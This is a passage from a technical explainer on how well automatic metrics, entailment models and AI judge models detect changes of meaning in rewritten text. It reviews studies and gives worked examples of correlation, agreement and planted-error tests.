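The effect sizes come from one rewriting model and one family of prompts, so they may not carry over to other assistants or wordings. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording a judge's prompt made verdicts less consistent on all four tasks it tested, most of all on rating coherence. A checklist's tone may also influence the verdict. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a classifier given only the criterion's wording, without the text being judged, predicted a judge's verdicts well above chance. Criteria with negative words tended to go with negative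 verdicts. When the researchers reversed a criterion's meaning, the judge often kept its verdict. Kaliutau's checklist consists mostly of grounds for rejection, so it might raise the rejection rate for faithful rewrites too.

A developer can test the checklist on rewrites that several people consider faithful and that change as much wording as the rewrites that alter the meaning. The checklist also needs to match the user's instruction. Kaliutau's version forbids dropped claims, so it would probably reject nearly every rewrite when the user asked for a shorter text.

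### Missing hedges

Judges have more trouble with some commitments than with others. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The researchers made small edits to the claims and kept the edits that at least two of three annotators agreed had the intended effect. They set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of harmless edits, such as a change of register.

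At those settings, the judges changed their verdicts on 31.9% of the edits that made a claim too strong. They did so for 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21.0% of removed hedges. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of all the overstatements. B is missing hedges, so it is the kind of rewrite these judges were most likely to miss.

The task was harder than checking a rewrite, because the judges had to compare a claim with evidence instead of with an earlier version of the claim. This may be why GLM and Qwen did much better on Kaliutau's bare changes. Both studies used small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may miss less.

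High agreement with people can hide this weakness if few texts in the test changed meaning. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a judge checked 2,400 reworded test questions for lost information and found five failures. Its verdicts matched people's 94% of the time. A program that approved every question would have disagreed with the judge only on those five, so it would have matched people about as well.

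### Meaning checks in writing tools

Companies already use judge models to build writing tools, mostly before release. *Proofread* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of Google's Gboard keyboard that corrects a whole message with one tap. The team used a language model to check for differences in meaning when filtering the training data, comparing versions of the system, and computing the reward for further training. This training reduced the share of outputs with grammatical errors from 9.7% to 5.7%, but the share with a different meaning rose slightly, from 10.6% to 11.5%, even though the reward covered both.

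The check behind those figures compares the output with a known correct answer, which doesn't exist for a message someone has just typed. Even in the training data, the intended meaning could be uncertain. One garbled greeting contains "hey si", and the data include both "Hey sir" and "Hey sister" as acceptable corrections. The description of the live system covers ways to make it faster but mentions no check on meaning before the user sees the result.

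Speed is one likely reason. The team had cut the median response time to about 0.19 seconds, and a second model that wrote out its reasoning would add noticeably to that. Another likely reason is the size of the judge. Microsoft's and Amazon's teams both used large judges to evaluate small models meant to run on a user's own device. Running such a judge on every rewrite would mean sending the text to a server, which would remove much of the benefit of a local model.

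Some small services check each output with simpler tools before returning it. They may reject a rewrite if its embedding similarity to the source is too low, or if a protected number, link or quotation is missing, and then try again or return an error. These checks are fast, but they would accept B.

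## Checking the scores against human ratings

Researchers usually judge a meaning-preservation metric by comparing its scores with people's ratings of the same rewrites. The result depends heavily on which rewrites people rated and what question they answered. For example, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.68 across five older collections but was 0.11 on a newer one.

### Correlation with the average rating

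Researchers ask several people to read each source and its rewrite and rate how well the rewrite keeps the source's meaning, often from 1 to 5. They average the ratings for each pair, run the metric on the same pairs, and calculate how closely the metric's scores correlate with the average ratings.

Suppose people gave the four launch rewrites the invented ratings below. The BLEU scores are the ones calculated earlier.

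| Rewrite | Average rating | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.00 |
| B | 3 | 0.52 |
| C | 2 | 0.58 |
| D | 1 | 0.58 |

The Pearson correlation between ratings x and scores y is:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, 2.75 and 0.42. A rewrite adds to the top of the fraction if it is above average on both lists or below average on both, and subtracts otherwise. The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and around 0 if there is no linear trend. The top is −1.32 and the bottom is 1.44, so r is about −0.92. Among these four rewrites, those with higher BLEU scores tend to have lower human ratings.

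The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of raw numbers, so only the order matters. BLEU ranks the four rewrites in the exact reverse of the human order (D is slightly ahead of C before rounding), so the Spearman correlation is −1.

Adding 0.5 to every score would leave both correlations unchanged, so a developer can't use either one to set a threshold. Large differences in quality also tend to affect the correlations most. If many of the rated rewrites are about the wrong subject, a metric can achieve a high correlation by scoring those rewrites low, even if it never detects a dropped hedge.

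### Agreement among the raters

An average rating is a poor target if the raters disagree about most of the rewrites. Researchers often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same rewrite. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole collection. For ratings on a scale, disagreement is often the squared difference, so 5 against 1 counts sixteen times as much as 5 against 4.

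Suppose two raters give A a 5 and a 4, B two 3s, C a 2 and a 3, and D two 1s. The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their average, Dₒ, is 0.5. The eight ratings form 28 possible pairs, whose average squared difference, Dₑ, is about 3.86. Alpha is 1 − 0.5/3.86, or about 0.87. It would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Alpha depends on the rewrites as well as the raters. Two people who often differ by one point will get a high alpha on a mixture of excellent and terrible rewrites, because Dₑ is large, but a low alpha if every rewrite is slightly off. Good agreement about obvious errors is therefore weak evidence that people would agree about a missing "probably". People agreed only weakly when Belem and colleagues asked them which of two texts sounded more certain.

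The number of raters also matters, because random errors in the ratings tend to lower every metric's correlation with them, even a perfect metric's. Among the older collections that Pauli and colleagues reused to compare metrics, one has 3,800 medical rewrites with a single rating each, and another has 65 simplified sentences with 25 ratings each. One careless rating directly affects the first collection but barely changes an average in the second.

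### Similar meaning or preserved content

Yamshchikov and colleagues asked people "how similar is the meaning of these two sentences". The raters didn't have to consider what change the rewriter was supposed to make. This explains why restaurant reviews rewritten with the opposite sentiment got low ratings in their study, even though the rewriters had done what they were asked.

Pauli and colleagues told their raters which style the rewrite was meant to have, then asked how well it preserved the content unrelated to that style. In their guidelines, they ask raters to look for dropped information, invented information and mixed-up facts, except where the requested change requires them.

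The second question is better for a flag because it allows for changes the user asked for. It is also harder to answer, because raters have to decide how much of the difference comes from the request, and two careful raters may disagree.

### The author and the outside reader

The raters in both studies were crowd workers judging other people's sentences. They can tell what a source would normally mean, but not what its writer intended. If the writer of the launch email included "probably" only to be polite, a rater may mark B down for dropping it even though the writer is happy with the change. A writer might also reject a rewrite that every rater accepts, because the source was badly worded and the assistant copied the mistake.

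Asking authors to rate rewrites of their own text would bring the ratings closer to the intended meaning. But because authors already know what they meant, they may not notice that a rewrite suggests something else. The person who wrote the launch email knows that nobody has set a date and may overlook the word "defer" in A. A colleague without that knowledge could conclude that the launch is slipping. Outside readers are therefore better at judging how a rewrite comes across, although authors know better whether that is what they wanted.

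A study could question both the author and outside readers. The author would first answer a few questions about the original message, such as how sure they are of the advice and how many tests must finish, before seeing any rewrite that could influence their answers. One group of outside readers would then answer the same questions from the original, and another group from the rewrite. If the first group matched the author and the second didn't, the assistant probably changed the meaning. If neither group matched, the original was already unclear.

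A high correlation with crowd workers' ratings shows that a metric agrees with how people normally read the source. That reading is usually a reasonable substitute for what the author meant, but the correlation can't reveal the cases where the two differ.

### High correlations on older data

Yamshchikov and colleagues compared 13 metrics on 14,000 sentence pairs, with at least three raters per pair. Word Mover's Distance did best, with a correlation of 0.92. It represents each text as a set of word embeddings and calculates the smallest total distance needed to move one set onto the other. METEOR got 0.91, BERTScore 0.89 and BLEU 0.72.

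These figures make the metrics look better than they are. They compare averages for 14 groups of 1,000 sentence pairs, and seven of the groups contain randomly matched sentences. A metric can therefore do well just by scoring unrelated sentences lower than related ones. Within the seven groups of related sentences, the published averages for Word Mover's Distance and BERTScore each have a correlation of only about 0.1 with the human ratings. Seven averages are too few for a precise estimate, but the metrics also rank these groups differently from people. People put the sentiment rewrites last, while nearly all the metrics put them somewhere in the middle.

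Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer*, compared scores with ratings for individual rewrites, which is closer to what a flag has to do. The rewrites came from systems that made informal sentences formal, with five systems for each of four languages. People had rated how close each rewrite was to its source on a six-point scale from completely dissimilar to completely equivalent. These are some of the Spearman correlations:

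| Metric | English | Italian | Brazilian Portuguese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| BLEU, against the source | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| BLEU, against a human rewrite | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

The most successful metric, chrF, counts short sequences of characters that the two texts share. It doesn't represent meaning, so its success suggests that these rewrites tended to keep the meaning when they kept the wording.

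BLEU against a human rewrite did worst on single rewrites, although three quarters of the automatic evaluations of meaning in earlier formality research had used it. But when Briakou and colleagues compared whole systems, BLEU did best, picking the better of two systems in 30 of 40 comparisons, while chrF did so in 22. People had ranked the systems on overall quality instead of meaning alone, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, a metric that is nearly useless for judging a single rewrite can evidently help in choosing between systems.

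*A large-scale computational study of content preservation measures for text style transfer* (Babakov, Dale and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest comparison, testing 57 metrics on 19 collections of rated pairs. On the ten collections that came from style transfer, the best sentence encoder and the best model that processes both texts together each averaged 0.55, and the best word-overlap metric averaged 0.41. The Mutual Implication Score, which the same researchers built from two-way entailment with extra training on duplicate questions, averaged 0.54. Ordinary entailment classifiers run in both directions averaged 0.43 to 0.47, so the extra training helped.

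Agreement with human ratings depended more on the kind of style being changed than on which of the leading metrics was used. The Mutual Implication Score reached 0.69 on formality, 0.60 on old-fashioned English and 0.50 on removing insults, but only 0.28 on sentiment. The best score on sentiment was 0.39, from a version of BLEURT. The Mutual Implication Score probably did badly on sentiment because a successful change of sentiment usually breaks entailment, even when the rest of the content is intact.

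Many researchers chose metrics without this kind of evidence. Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023), in *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, reviewed 89 papers on style transfer, 66 of which measured content preservation automatically. Those 66 papers used 35 different metrics in total, and researchers had checked only 15 of them against human ratings.

Ostheimer and colleagues reached even that count by a lenient rule. They treated a metric as validated for every style once someone had validated it for one, and they knew of no study that had tested this assumption. Babakov and colleagues' results for sentiment give good reason to doubt it. Studies also reached opposite conclusions about the same metric. One found a high correlation with human ratings for BLEU against the source, and another found a low one. Such disagreements are hard to check because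 only 5 of the 68 papers with human evaluations had released the ratings.

### A test set that separates wording from meaning

By 2025, the published evidence on similarity metrics was puzzling. In theory they are unsuitable for style transfer, because any successful change of style lowers the score, but in practice they agreed with people about as well as judge models did. Pauli and colleagues suspected that the older data were responsible. They built a set of 500 rewrites in which similarity to the source would be a bad guide to preserved content. Each source has two rewrites:

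- The first changes the style strongly, with a lot of new wording, and keeps the content.
- The second changes the style less and stays closer to the original wording, but contains an error in the content. It swaps, drops or invents a piece of information.

The headline about the two presidents' lunch comes from this set. In another item, the task is to make "I don't appreciate your lack of effort" more polite. The faithful rewrite is "I would like to express my concern regarding the effort being put forth". The unfaithful one is "I would appreciate less effort in the area", which reuses more of the source's words but reverses its meaning. Raters judged both to be polite, but similarity metrics scored the unfaithful one higher.

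Pauli and colleagues wrote 100 of the rewrites by hand, half to change the sentiment of news headlines and half to remove toxic language. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the other 400. It wrote the source sentences, rewrote each one strongly and mildly, and then added an error to the mild version. These rewrites make headlines catchier, emails more polite, requests more persuasive and slang more formal. In one of the formal rewrites, a plan to binge-watch Netflix became a plan to binge-watch Hulu.

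Three people from a pool of five British crowd workers rated each rewrite. They agreed well on content preservation (alpha = 0.768), though the sharp contrast between the two kinds of rewrite probably helped. Alpha ranged from 0.645 for politeness to 0.817 for formality, with sentiment at 0.676. Style ratings averaged 4.27 out of 5, so most of the bad rewrites failed on content rather than style.

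The table shows Spearman correlations with the average human rating of content preservation. The first column of figures is an average over five existing collections of style transfer system outputs, and the second is an average over three existing collections of human rewrites. The third covers the whole new test set, and the last covers only its 50 sentiment rewrites. The likelihood method is the one that scores each token under three instructions.

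| Metric | System outputs | Human rewrites | New test set | Sentiment only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.13 | −0.79 |
| BERTScore | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| BLEURT | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| QuestEval | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Likelihood method, 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 judge, 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
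| Llama 3 judge, 70B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

These figures come from the study's preprint, which Pauli and colleagues published in November 2025. BERTScore, BLEURT and cosine similarity beat the large judge on older systems' outputs but fall far behind it on the new test set.

With 3-billion-parameter models, the likelihood method did much better than using the model as a judge by asking it for a rating (0.54 against 0.31), but with 8-billion-parameter models the judge was slightly ahead. The likelihood method was faster, taking 0.07 seconds per rewrite on the researchers' machine against 0.37 for the judge, which matters for a check that runs while the user waits.

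Dilution may partly explain its poor result on sentiment. A faithful but enthusiastic version of a headline contains many words that the model couldn't have predicted, while the near-copy with the wrong name contains only one or two.

### Why the ranking changed

Pauli and colleagues attribute this to the older data, in which wording and meaning tended to change together. Older systems often failed by producing sentences that differed from the source in both wording and meaning, and often succeeded by copying most of the source. Counting shared words therefore predicted the ratings well, which would explain why even BLEU reached 0.58.

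The collections of human rewrites have a different flaw in that they contain few serious errors, because people rarely drop or invent information when they rewrite carefully. These collections mostly test whether a metric can distinguish good rewrites from slightly better ones. Every similarity metric in the table did worse on human rewrites than on system outputs.

In the new test set, rewrites that change the meaning tend to stay closer to the original wording than faithful rewrites do. BLEU's correlation with human ratings was most negative in the part that Pauli and colleagues wrote by hand, at −0.79 for sentiment and −0.51 for toxic language. It was between −0.07 and −0.15 for the four sets from GPT-4o-mini, which may have reworded the faulty versions more than it was supposed to.

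The explanation fits the results well, but the evidence for it is indirect, because the old and new collections also differ in their styles, raters and rewriting systems. A more direct test would calculate the correlations only among rewrites that share about the same proportion of words with their sources. If the explanation is right, the similarity metrics should then lose most of their advantage on the older data.

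### Combinations missing from the test set

The new test set is also biased, because it pairs heavy rewording with preserved content and light rewording with errors. A metric could therefore do well just by preferring texts that look unlike the source. On the sentiment rewrites, reversing the sign of the BLEU scores would give a correlation of 0.79, higher than the 70B judge's 0.72. On the whole set it would give only 0.13, so a preference for dissimilar texts can't explain most of the judge's 0.78. But the design partly explains the near-zero and negative results for similarity metrics. Those results show that the metrics can fail badly, but not how often they would do so on an assistant's normal output.

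Light, faithful edits, such as a corrected comma or a replaced slang word, are largely missing, though they are probably common when people ask an assistant to polish something. Similarity metrics should give these edits high scores, which would be correct. Heavy rewrites that contain an error are also largely missing. In Kaliutau's audit, judge models approved many more altered sentences when the rest of the passage had been reworded too. The judge's correlation of 0.78 therefore comes from short texts that stay close to their source, where errors are relatively easy to find.

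All 500 rewrites are also short, mostly single sentences, and a model wrote four fifths of them along with their sources. Errors could be easier to miss in a 300-word email written by a person. Pauli and colleagues tried only one prompt for the judge, although judges can be sensitive to wording, and all their judges came from the Llama 3 family, which newer models have long since surpassed. A current model with a carefully written prompt might do better.

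The comparison includes no entailment metric, which is a serious gap. Babakov and colleagues found that two-way entailment was among the best methods for formality, but they tested it on the older kind of data, where a sentence encoder did equally well. An entailment classifier should be more likely than cosine similarity to reject "less effort" as a version of "your lack of effort", but it would probably also reject many of the faithful sentiment rewrites. Running the Mutual Implication Score on the 500 rewrites would test both predictions with little work, since the ratings are public.

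Most of the errors are changes to facts, such as a different person, a missing detail or an invented one. Pauli and colleagues report one correlation for all the errors together, which doesn't show whether a metric detects a swapped name more reliably than a missing detail. They also didn't set out to test changes of commitment, like the dropped hedge in B or the weakened condition in C.

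## Testing the measures with known changes of meaning

A developer can test whether a measure detects a dropped hedge by removing one on purpose and checking the score. Planting changes like this gives a separate result for each kind of error, which a single correlation with human ratings can't provide. It also requires few raters, because the tester already knows which text is wrong.

### How the test works

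The tester takes a source, s, and prepares two versions of it. The paraphrase, p, keeps the meaning in new wording. The altered copy, f, keeps the wording except for one change that alters the meaning. A measure m passes if it gives the paraphrase the higher score, and its accuracy over N sources is the share of passes:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[m(sᵢ, pᵢ) > m(sᵢ, fᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Rewrites A and D of the launch email are one such pair. Random guessing would score 50%, but a measure that follows the wording can do much worse, as BLEU does on A and D.

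*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) produces altered copies automatically by turning a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changing one part of the graph and generating a new sentence from it. Adding a negation turned "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" into "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it". The paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", shares far fewer words with the original than the altered copy does. Two people checked 200 altered copies and agreed that nearly all changed the meaning.

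An easier kind of test leaves out the paraphrase and checks only whether a measure detects a change. He et al. damaged human translations and summaries by increasing amounts and checked whether the average score kept falling. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) also grades the damage, using language models to write texts at six levels, from undamaged to badly damaged. A measure used to flag changes of meaning must also distinguish them from harmless rewording, which lowers many scores too.

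This difference in test design can change the result. He and colleagues list no metric as failing on negation, but BERTScore and several others did badly on it when *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) tested whether they scored a paraphrase above an altered copy.

### The minimum a measure should pass

A usable measure should give identical texts its highest score, give unrelated texts its lowest, and score a faithful paraphrase above a near-copy that reverses the claim.

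Cosine similarity and BERTScore are defined so that two identical texts get the highest possible score. A token-probability score may not give an exact copy the highest score, because a model instructed to rewrite a text may assign a higher probability to new wording.

Yamshchikov and colleagues proposed the condition on unrelated texts as a test for any measure of preserved meaning. Most of the 13 metrics they tried passed, but two that compared averages of older word vectors failed. Both gave unrelated Bible verses higher similarity scores than true paraphrases from another collection. Within each collection, they still scored paraphrases above unrelated texts, so the failure matters most to a developer who uses one threshold for every kind of text.

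The condition on near-copies is much harder to meet. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, while a faithful restatement replaces most of the words. He measured the overlap by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. In his texts, reversals averaged about 0.72 and full restatements about 0.06. The launch email follows the same pattern, with 0.67 for D and 0.12 for A.

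To separate wording from meaning, Frias wrote four versions of each source: a close paraphrase, a distant paraphrase, a close reversal and a distant reversal. He reported the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful version scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one. A perfect measure gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and 0 means every altered version scored higher than every faithful one.

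Frias tested nine encoder set-ups on two tasks. When he compared distant paraphrases with close reversals, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 comparisons. When he compared versions with similar wording, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. The two best encoders reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when distinguishing full reversals from paraphrases that shared as many words with the source.

Some embedding scores therefore respond to a reversal, but they respond more to differences in wording. This sensitivity is of little use for flagging changes of meaning, since real rewrites tend to follow the natural pattern. The test was also small, with 80 pairs and one annotator.

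### Negation and antonyms

When Li and colleagues tested 29 embedding models, negated copies scored at least as high as the paraphrase 29% of the time, and copies with an antonym, such as "small" for "big", did so 31% of the time. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a headline about a polar bear study that may help fight obesity. For most of the general-purpose embeddings, a close paraphrase was not clearly nearer to the headline than the headline's negation was.

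In a newer test, *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) compared both an English sentence and its altered copy with a translation of the original into another language. On all three of its collections, embedding models handled negation better than antonyms, swapped roles or vaguer terms. Part of the reason may be that neither English sentence shares much wording with the translation, so the altered copy loses its usual advantage of closer wording. The models were also newer. Current encoders probably handle negation better than their reputation suggests, as long as the faithful text doesn't differ in wording much more than the altered one does.

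Chen and Eger's experiment is the broadest comparison of the three families, though it dates from 2022. They planted nine kinds of meaning error in English sentences, including negations, wrong numbers, wrong names and missing words. The paraphrases were either human-approved or the result of translating a sentence into German and back. These are the average accuracies over the nine kinds:

| Measure | Accuracy |
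|---|---|
| BLEU | 27% |
| BERTScore | 61% |
| BARTScore, two versions | 64% and 78% |
| BLEURT | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, two models | 92% and 92% |

On negation alone, the entailment models were right more than 90% of the time, clearly ahead of most other metrics. Their training data contain many contradictions, and they compare the two sentences directly. BARTScore averages over tokens, so a single unlikely "not" has less effect on the score.

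Chen and Eger also found that every metric was less accurate when the paraphrases were looser. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points for some metrics but only about 2 for the entailment models. This is good evidence that entailment models depend less on shared wording than the other families of metrics do.

### Numbers and quantifiers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer was that Alice owns a 20% stake, and the wrong answer was that she owns 5%. The models placed the right answer closer to the question only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best on numbers such as 0.8, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit integers. Deng and colleagues think that training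 on the similarity of whole sentences does little to make models represent exact numbers.

This task is harder than checking a rewrite, because it requires working out that 20 is more than 15, while checking a rewrite only requires detecting that 20% became 5%. Frias tested that kind of detection more directly by changing quantities and units in instructions, using the encoder from a working software system. AUROC was 0.16 on one set of texts and 0.07 on another, so the altered instructions usually scored higher than the faithful rewrites.

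The entailment models in Chen and Eger's study were right on more than 90% of the number errors. The paraphrases spelled the numbers out, so a metric had to accept "one hundred billion dollars" for "$100 billion" and reject "$814 billion". In another example, the source gave 1.3 million deaths a year. BLEURT scored the copy with 6.9 million at 0.77 and the paraphrase with "one point three million" at 0.68. The entailment model scored the altered copy at 0.00 and the paraphrase at 0.78.

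A separate check on numbers, like the one Babakov and colleagues used for times and addresses, could catch most of these errors. Quantifiers are harder to extract, and none of these experiments tested a change like "both" to "one" in rewrite C.

### Who did what to whom

"The auditors briefed the engineers" and "The engineers briefed the auditors" contain the same words but describe different events. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a 2019 collection of sentence pairs with very similar wording. Its creators made the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back, and human raters marked which pairs were paraphrases. Counting shared words does not help separate the paraphrases from the other pairs. According to Frias, models failed on the pairs that weren't paraphrases until developers trained them on such pairs.

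PAWS shows whether a measure is sensitive to word order, but it has no heavily reworded paraphrases, which a flag must accept. Li and colleagues used its true paraphrases as one of their two starting points. Many embedding models scored above 0.90 on these, on a combined measure of accuracy and AUROC. The best model scored 0.80 on freer paraphrases from ChatGPT. The PAWS paraphrases were easier to recognise as faithful because they were nearly as close to the source as the altered copies were.

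Copies with swapped roles scored at least as high as the paraphrase 21% of the time across the embedding models. One such copy had the tiger biting the snake instead of the snake biting the tiger. An embedding of "tiger" represents mostly the same things whether the tiger bites or is bitten.

None of these studies tested token probabilities or entailment on swapped roles alone. Li and colleagues couldn't test entailment fairly on their data because they had used an entailment model to select the altered copies.

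Chen and Eger tested the metrics on sentences with changed names and pronouns. In one, President George W. Bush "says she believes in markets". BERTScore gave this sentence 0.982 and a correct paraphrase 0.980, while an entailment model gave the sentence 0.00 and the paraphrase 0.95. BARTScore gave a sentence in which "Reagan" had been changed to "Nicole" a higher score than a correct paraphrase. The entailment models scored above 90% on both kinds of error.

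### Certainty and frequency

The system Frias audited used cosine similarity to check whether rewritten instructions kept their meaning. It approved all 56 altered instructions in his test, including one that changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug". It did worst on changes from "must" to "should". In one set, every instruction with this change scored higher than every faithful rewrite (an AUROC of 0), and in the other set, the AUROC was 0.13. The sets contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, so the exact values are uncertain.

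"Must" and "should" occur in similar contexts, so swapping them barely changes a sentence's embedding. Some people would also call them synonyms. *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) describes a system designed to disguise an author's style without changing the content, and its rules treat "should", "ought" and "must" as interchangeable. Replacing "must" with "should" might be harmless in casual advice, but in a safety instruction it turns an obligation into a recommendation. A tester has to decide which kind of text the flag is for before labelling the change an error.

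Entailment models may also miss changes in certainty. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that an entailment model often treated accusations and reported speech as fact. Given "The man anticipated cold weather on his trip", it gave a high entailment score to a statement that assumed the cold weather had happened. A model that ignores "anticipated" may also ignore "I think", so rewrite B could pass the forward check. These individual examples don't show how often dropped hedges go undetected.

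General language models also have trouble reasoning with such words. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "might" and "probably". Most tended to favour one answer, either "yes" or "no", whether or not the inference was valid.

A judge model does better when its prompt asks only about certainty. Belem and colleagues used medical reports to make 160 pairs of original and rewritten text, with each rewrite keeping, raising or lowering the certainty. Their judge model's verdicts generally matched the intended direction. The best evidence on changes of frequency, such as "often" to "always", also comes from judge models, in Kaliutau's audit.

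### Omissions and additions

Tianxing He and colleagues cut words from the ends of news summaries and compared what remained with summaries by other people. BERTScore's F1 didn't fall steadily as more words were cut. Recall fell as expected, but precision rose and cancelled out the drop, probably because different people's summaries of an article resemble each other most at the start. The source-to-output version of BARTScore also failed. Every metric passed the same test on single-sentence translations, where the two human translations being compared were nearly identical. A polished email usually stays close to the original draft, so BERTScore should do better on it than on the summaries.

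The results for other omissions depend on how the tester created the omissions. Most metrics in Chen and Eger's study handled omissions well, but those omissions were made by removing random words, which also damages the grammar. When an assistant drops a caveat, the sentence is still fluent. When Frias deleted whole constraints from instructions, AUROC was 0.48 and 0.47, about the same as guessing.

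In Li and colleagues' test, copies with something missing scored at least as high as the paraphrase only 10% of the time. This probably makes omissions look easier to detect than they are, because the researchers kept only copies that an entailment model confidently labelled as contradictions. Leaving out a detail rarely contradicts the source, so many of the omissions they kept may have been unusual ones, such as a missing "not".

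Training an encoder to penalise omissions may make contradictions harder to flag. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes an encoder trained to ignore style and to penalise missing, added and altered facts. On standard entailment pairs, the gap in average cosine between entailments and contradictions shrank from 0.22 to 0.08. Some narrowing is appropriate because many entailed sentences omit details. For example, "A person is reaching up" leaves out the orange shirt mentioned in the original. But the average cosine for contradictions also rose, from 0.30 to about 0.80.

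To test additions, Chen and Eger inserted a second noun after an existing one, turning "I love dogs" into "I love dogs and cats". This was among the easier changes for similarity metrics to detect. The new word lowers BERTScore's precision, and nothing in the original makes it likely under a token-probability model. The forward entailment check should catch it too, because loving dogs doesn't entail loving cats. Real additions are often more plausible than random nouns. An assistant might add "as agreed" to a request, and a model trained on many formal emails could assign those words a fairly high probability.

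### Stance and tone

Yamshchikov and colleagues' data include restaurant reviews changed to express the opposite sentiment. BERTScore gave these reversed reviews the same average score as formality rewrites, although people rated them much lower. A metric that compares only the nouns in the two texts did even worse, scoring the reversed reviews as closer to their sources than the rewrites or paraphrases in any other group. A reversed review usually keeps the nouns, such as "service" and "food", and changes the adjectives.

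Chen and Eger replaced adjectives with random ones, partly to imitate errors about a speaker's feelings. Entailment models detected more than 90% of these replacements. This suggests they would detect a review changing from "awful" to "excellent", but subtler changes, such as firm opposition becoming mild concern, remain untested.

A test of tone has to change only the tone and vary the instruction. The score should stay high when the instruction asked for the new tone, and the measure should flag the change when the instruction asked only for corrected grammar. None of these experiments did both.

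### Results by kind of change

In the table, "not tested" means none of these studies tested that kind of change for that family. "Average only" means Chen and Eger's overall accuracy includes that kind of change.

| Change | Embeddings | Token probabilities | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | missed in 29% of tests (Li and colleagues) | notices damage (He and colleagues); otherwise average only | over 90% right (Chen and Eger) |
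| Antonyms | missed in 31% (Li and colleagues) | not tested | not tested |
| Numbers | 54% right, near chance (Deng and colleagues) | average only | over 90% right (Chen and Eger) |
| Quantifiers | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Swapped roles | missed in 21% (Li and colleagues) | not tested | not tested |
| Names and pronouns | average only | average only | over 90% right (Chen and Eger) |
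| "Must" to "should" | AUROC 0 and 0.13 (Frias) | not tested | not tested separately |
| Frequency | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Omissions | BERTScore F1 misses cut endings (He and colleagues) | BARTScore misses cut endings (He and colleagues) | average only |
| Additions | average only | average only | average only |
| Reversed stance | BERTScore misses it (Yamshchikov and colleagues) | not tested | over 90% right on changed adjectives (Chen and Eger) |
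| Tone alone | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Entailment has the best results on the kinds of change that have been tested, but the untested kinds include changes to quantifiers and frequency, and there is little evidence on hedges. Changes of these three kinds leave a rewrite sounding most like its source.

### From planted changes to real rewrites

A measure that catches 90% of planted changes may catch far fewer real ones. One reason is that the tester chooses the mixture. If wₖ is the share of altered rewrites with error k, and rₖ is the share of those the flag catches, then the overall detection rate is:

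R = Σₖ wₖrₖ

Suppose a flag catches 95% of wrong numbers and 20% of dropped hedges. It catches 57.5% of errors on a test with equal numbers of each, but 27.5% if nine in ten of an assistant's real errors are dropped hedges and the rest are wrong numbers. The formula also assumes that each altered rewrite contains one kind of error, but a real rewrite may contain several.

Several errors together can be easier to detect than one. When Chen and Eger combined a wrong number with a negation, average accuracy rose by 28 percentage points, because the altered copy resembled the source less closely. But harmless rewording, which is common in most rewrites, can hide an error, as it did in Kaliutau's audit. A rewrite might have one softened verb, one missing condition and twenty harmless substitutions. Its score could be low because of the substitutions or high because both errors are small, and testing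 one change at a time doesn't show which.

Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well a measure can flag a single rewrite. Suppose a measure gives the faithful and altered versions of one email 0.95 and 0.90, and those of another 0.85 and 0.80. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no threshold separates the faithful versions from the altered ones.

A good result on one set of planted changes may not carry over to another. Frias tested an entailment model on his altered instructions. Its AUROC was 0.83 on the first set but 0.53 on a second set, which was written in a separate session. The second set had only ten faithful rewrites, so the true value could be from about 0.36 to 0.71. Entailment models may also work less well on instructions than on statements, because an instruction such as "Withhold the drug" is neither true nor false.

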